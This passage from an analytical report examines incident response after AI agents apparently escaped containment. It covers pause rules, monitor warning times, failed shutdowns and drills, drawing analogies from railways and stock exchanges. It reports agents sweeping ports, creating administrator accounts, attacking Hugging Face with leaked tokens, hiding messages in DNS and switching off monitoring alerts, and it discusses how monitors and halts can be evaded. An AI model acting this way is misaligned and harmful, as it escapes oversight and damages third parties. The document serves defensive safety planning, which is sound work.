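The rule requires whoever wants to continue a run to justify doing so. A responder who is unsure should now stop the run, whereas under the old practice they let it continue unless they had a reason to stop it. This fits the cost rule described earlier, as long as the pause causes little disruption and can be reversed.

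### The same rule on 27 June

The monitors that OpenAI now relies on were not running on the July evaluations, and the alarm of 27 June came from a separate network tool. That alarm was about a port sweep, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation. If the thirty-minute rule had applied, whether they had to pause would have depended on what "false positive" means.

| An alarm counts as false if | Was the 27 June alarm false? | Result under the rule |
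|---|---|---|
| The reported activity did not happen | No, agents had swept the ports | Pause |
| The activity happened but seems to be a harmless part of a task | Yes, if responders thought so | The run continues |
| The activity happened, staff had authorised it, and a check shows that the agents are still confined | No, because agents had already created two administrator accounts | Pause |

Applying the second meaning would have led to the same decision the on-call staff made. Many people also use the term this way in daily work, calling any alarm that turns out not to matter a "false positive."

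OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by adopting the third meaning in writing. The first meaning is simpler, but it would pause every hacking test that includes a planned port sweep, and staff would soon look for ways round it. The third lets a test continue if its designers listed port sweeps in advance and the responder has checked that the agents can't reach anything else.

The September incident suggests that the problem persists. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found it had misinterpreted some alerts. When an agent did not get the information it requested, OpenAI sometimes concluded that the agent's attempt to reach outside its isolated environment had failed, although its requests had already left that environment.

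A pause on 27 June would have come about 40 hours before agents first ran their own plug-in programs on the server, at 04:55 UTC on 29 June. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later, because the agents got out through a different weakness in July. They would probably have looked for one whenever the tests resumed, unless someone had used the pause to find out why they were cooperating.

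### Would the new monitoring have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. One of them had shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials with the others at 09:41 on 10 July, which was an obvious danger sign, but that was only 19 hours earlier. The monitor would therefore have had to react to something before that, perhaps the agents' return to the internet on 8 July.

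That is believable, because the agents often described their actions plainly in their written reasoning. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A fairly simple monitor could detect statements like this.

The test was still easy. OpenAI acknowledges that it used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident, so the monitor will look better on this test than it would on an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI similarly replayed a small set of past episodes of misbehaviour under new safeguards for long-running models. The safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it already knew about these episodes too.

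Part of the improvement doesn't depend on hindsight. In July, OpenAI already had monitors that covered many training runs but not these evaluations, and turning them on for the evaluations might have paged someone. OpenAI could check this by running the July version of the monitor on the July records. If that version also gives more than a day's warning, the failure was mainly a lack of coverage. If only the new version does, the claimed improvement depends much more on hindsight.

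A fair test would also count false pages over the same weeks. If OpenAI ran a million monitored tasks a month, one false page per 10,000 tasks would mean about three a day, which a rota could handle by Google's standard. One per 1,000 would mean 33 a day, and responders would soon start looking for quick reasons to close them.

The September escape was closer to a fair test because the agent used a new route. It hid its messages in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and the monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes. That supports OpenAI's confidence in its detection. But according to Mediafax, OpenAI then searched for similar cases and found some that the monitor had not rated severely enough. The monitor may never page anyone about a real escape if it rates the escape too low.

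### When nobody stops the run

In September, the monitor should have triggered an automatic shutdown, but the shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Someone eventually stopped the run by hand. If the thirty-minute rule covered this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours, though they still responded more than twice as fast as in July.

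It is unclear why the reviewer who acknowledged the alert did not stop the run. The reviewer may have expected the automatic shutdown to work. Such reliance is a risk in any system that has both a human stop and an automatic one, because each can seem to make the other unnecessary.

On British railways, the older Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a caution or stop signal, and applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. This stops the train if the driver has collapsed. But drivers on busy lines press the button so often that they can do it out of habit and then pass a red light. The newer Train Protection and Warning System applies the brakes if the train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, even if the driver has pressed the button.

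An AI developer needs a system like the newer railway one. Acknowledging a page should be treated only as evidence that someone is awake, and the countdown to a halt should continue until that person records a finding that justifies carrying on. OpenAI announced in August that it was working on a system to terminate evaluations if nobody answers a page. That system would resemble the older railway one, and it would not have helped in September if acknowledging the page had stopped the countdown. OpenAI's longer-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

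The stop should also work if the monitor fails. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks (Ghaffary, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, 2026). If the monitor sends a regular signal and the agent may run only while that signal arrives, switching off the monitor also stops the agent. The signal has to come from a machine the agent can't reach, or the agent could imitate it.

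NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The monitor did catch it, but the run continued. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was its second such pause in about two months (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). American lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches" at the time (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). A law requiring a kill switch would not help much unless it also required companies to test the switch.

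### Automatic pauses on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges began pausing trading automatically in the years after the crash of October 1987. Under the current American rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The first two pauses do not apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes.

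The exchange can use these "circuit breakers" without deciding whether a war, a rumour or a faulty program caused the fall, because the trigger is a number that everyone can see. Traders also know in advance how long the pause will last and how trading will restart.

A very short pause may be enough when programs are reacting to each other. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. The timing suggests the pause helped, but a single episode cannot show what would have happened without it.

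China had a much worse experience in January 2016 with new rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market fell 5 per cent, reopened, and reached the 7 per cent limit within minutes. Regulators then suspended the rules. After the first pause, investors had good reason to sell before the market closed. Economists call this the magnet effect, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can arise even when investors are rational.

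The American thresholds are further apart, and the evidence on them is more favourable. The 7 per cent pause took effect on four days in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the pauses had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect, though its members were partly judging their own system. Pauses in individual shares and funds worked less well on 24 August 2015, when there were 1,278 pauses across 471 shares and funds. Traders could not price a fund properly while some of the shares it held were not trading.

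Software can have the same problem. OpenAI once had an outage of about 30 minutes that affected several of its models. It traced the outage to an interaction between automated systems, after a protective circuit breaker had paused some scheduling of computing capacity. An organisation should therefore test what else stops, or keeps running without supervision, when one part halts.

AI developers may also face a version of the magnet effect. Researchers who know that an alert will halt a long run might split the run up or argue for a lower severity rating. Agents trained under such a rule might learn to avoid the behaviour that triggers the alert, or to hide it. The exchanges' fixed restart time is a poor model for AI runs, because buyers may return after 15 minutes, but an agent that restarts unchanged will probably resume the same behaviour.

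### Containing first, and checking one's own agents

Responders can contain an agent before they know its purpose if they have the tools ready. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type, or every run of a given agent, across the company. In July, the company had to find and stop workloads over several days. The tool will be useful only if it can reach everything, including model versions that staff have overlooked, as they did in July.

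Responders should preserve evidence when they halt a system. At Petro Rabigh, cutting the power to a safety controller erased its memory. Freezing a program and copying its memory usually takes little longer than killing it, and gives investigators a copy to examine.

Whenever a company publicly reports an attack by an unknown AI, each developer could also, with little effort, search its own records for contact with the victim. A named person could sign off on the result within a day. In July, a search would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but if OpenAI had completed one by 17 July, it might have stopped its agents before they took over part of its own research network on the 19th.

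Such a search can miss relevant traffic because the agents relayed some of it through other companies' services, and because many OpenAI projects presumably use Hugging Face for ordinary reasons. Searching for unusual transfers would have been more informative than searching for the company's name. On 12 July, for example, an agent used OpenAI's own server to fetch a 731-megabyte private file. A developer that finds nothing should still offer to compare records with the victim, which is how the two companies eventually found the connection.

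### Drills that nobody expects

A drill can show whether these measures work outside working hours. The organisers run a harmless agent that breaks a rule, let the real alarm sound, and record when people answer it, judge the cause, order the agent stopped and stop it. The automatic halt needs a separate drill in which everyone deliberately ignores the alarm.

An organisation that holds a drill every month for a year and meets its time limit in all twelve could still have a true failure rate as high as 22 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Timing each step separately is more useful than counting the drills that met the limit, because a single drill can show that nobody knows the director's phone number.

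Drills also act as false alarms. With twelve drills and one real emergency a year, only 1 page in 13 is real, and staff may start to assume that the next page is another drill. The organisation can avoid much of this harm by requiring the same first step for drills and real emergencies, so that a responder who suspects a drill still pauses the agent. It must also make sure that no message can go out to the public during a drill, as one did in Hawaii.

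RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) a year before the Hugging Face attack. The paper found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends exercises, and it calls on developers to set escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment, and on governments to agree on detection criteria and consider compulsory reporting.

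The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for heads of security at organisations that use AI agents or may be attacked by them. It recommends treating each agent as an insider with special access and strict limits. The report lists the steps that worked in the response, including replacing credentials in bulk and using AI to reconstruct the timeline, and sorts further tasks into those for this week, this month and this quarter.

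RAND and the alliance both consider ordinary security measures necessary but not sufficient. The main difference is that RAND wants to help developers and governments recognise an emergency faster, while the alliance wants to help victims recover from one faster. RAND's team wrote before any comparable incident, so their advice was untested. The alliance generalises from one attack, and it published six days after OpenAI admitted responsibility and a month before OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule fills part of the gap that RAND identified, but it applies only within OpenAI.

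### When a stop does harm

Every measure that makes stopping easier will cause some needless stops. On the invented figures used earlier for the 27 June alarm, pausing would be worth the money even with up to 199 needless pauses for each useful one. OpenAI has also lost a great deal of working time by acting late. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. According to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*, it had resumed training by late October after the September pause, but without internet access for its most advanced models during training.

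Frequent pages also tire responders, who may start approving whatever lets them go back to sleep. An organisation can set a limit, such as two pages a shift, and treat any breach as a fault for daytime staff to fix. Raising the alarm threshold to reduce pages is dangerous if nobody is told. If the threshold has to be raised, a named manager should approve the change and record which real dangers the organisation now expects to miss.

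An organisation can reduce the on-call responder's workload by having users review less serious cases. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one of OpenAI's systems, the monitor can pause a session, and the user then reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. The drawback is that the user is the person who most wants the work finished.

Attackers can also exploit automatic halts. An intruder who knows what triggers the halt could send a hospital's scheduling agent suspicious instructions every hour and keep it out of action. Stopping only one agent or one network connection, rather than all of them, limits the disruption. The organisation can require two independent signals before a more disruptive halt, though this adds some delay. Repeated halts with the same trigger should themselves count as an alarm. The organisation should not switch off the protection just because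 it has become a nuisance, as several pilots did with the collision system in the simulated attacks.

Some services are too important to stop. A nuclear reactor that shuts down automatically still gives off about 6 or 7 per cent of its full-power heat at first, so its designers also have to provide cooling. Similarly, a water utility has to keep water flowing when it stops the program. It can let the pumps hold their last safe settings, limit the chlorine dose with equipment the program cannot change, and rehearse manual control. If it can do none of these things, it has no safe way to stop the program and probably shouldn't have given the program control of the pumps.

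### A response chain on one page

The following example is for an organisation that runs AI agents. The time limits are illustrative and should be shorter where harm grows quickly.

| Time after the alarm | Role | Task | Default if the task is not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Monitoring system | Pages the duty responder and saves the logs | The agent pauses if the monitor's own signal is missing for 2 minutes |
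| 5 minutes | Duty responder | Answers the page and reads the evidence | The page goes to the deputy |
| 10 minutes | Deputy responder | Takes over if the duty responder has not answered | The agent pauses |
| 15 minutes | Whoever answered | Closes the alarm only if the activity did not happen, or if staff had authorised it and the agent is still confined | The agent pauses |
| 30 minutes | Incident lead | Checks from a separate system that the pause has worked, and looks for other agents doing the same | The agent's network connection closes |
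| 60 minutes | Liaison officer | Warns anyone the agent may have reached, even if the cause is unknown | The incident lead sends a prepared warning |
| 24 hours | Incident lead | Searches older records for similar cases and makes any report the law requires | The agent stays off and the director takes over the search |
| Restart | Incident lead and service owner together | Explain in writing why the behaviour occurred and what has changed | The agent stays off |

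Anyone listed in the table may pause the agent at any time without asking for approval, and the director hears about the pause. Nobody may extend a time limit during an incident.

At the invented water utility, the alarm sounded at 22:21 while the only operator was busy with a valve. The page would have gone to the on-call engineer at 22:26. If he had not answered either, the program would have paused at 22:31. If he had answered, he would have found no order for the rising chlorine dose, and the program would have paused by 22:36, after sending 72 commands instead of 560. The pause would also have had to return the chlorine to a fixed safe dose, because the last setting was already too high and there might have been nobody at the controls to correct it. The hospital and the neighbouring town would have heard about the problem by 23:21, more than four hours sooner.
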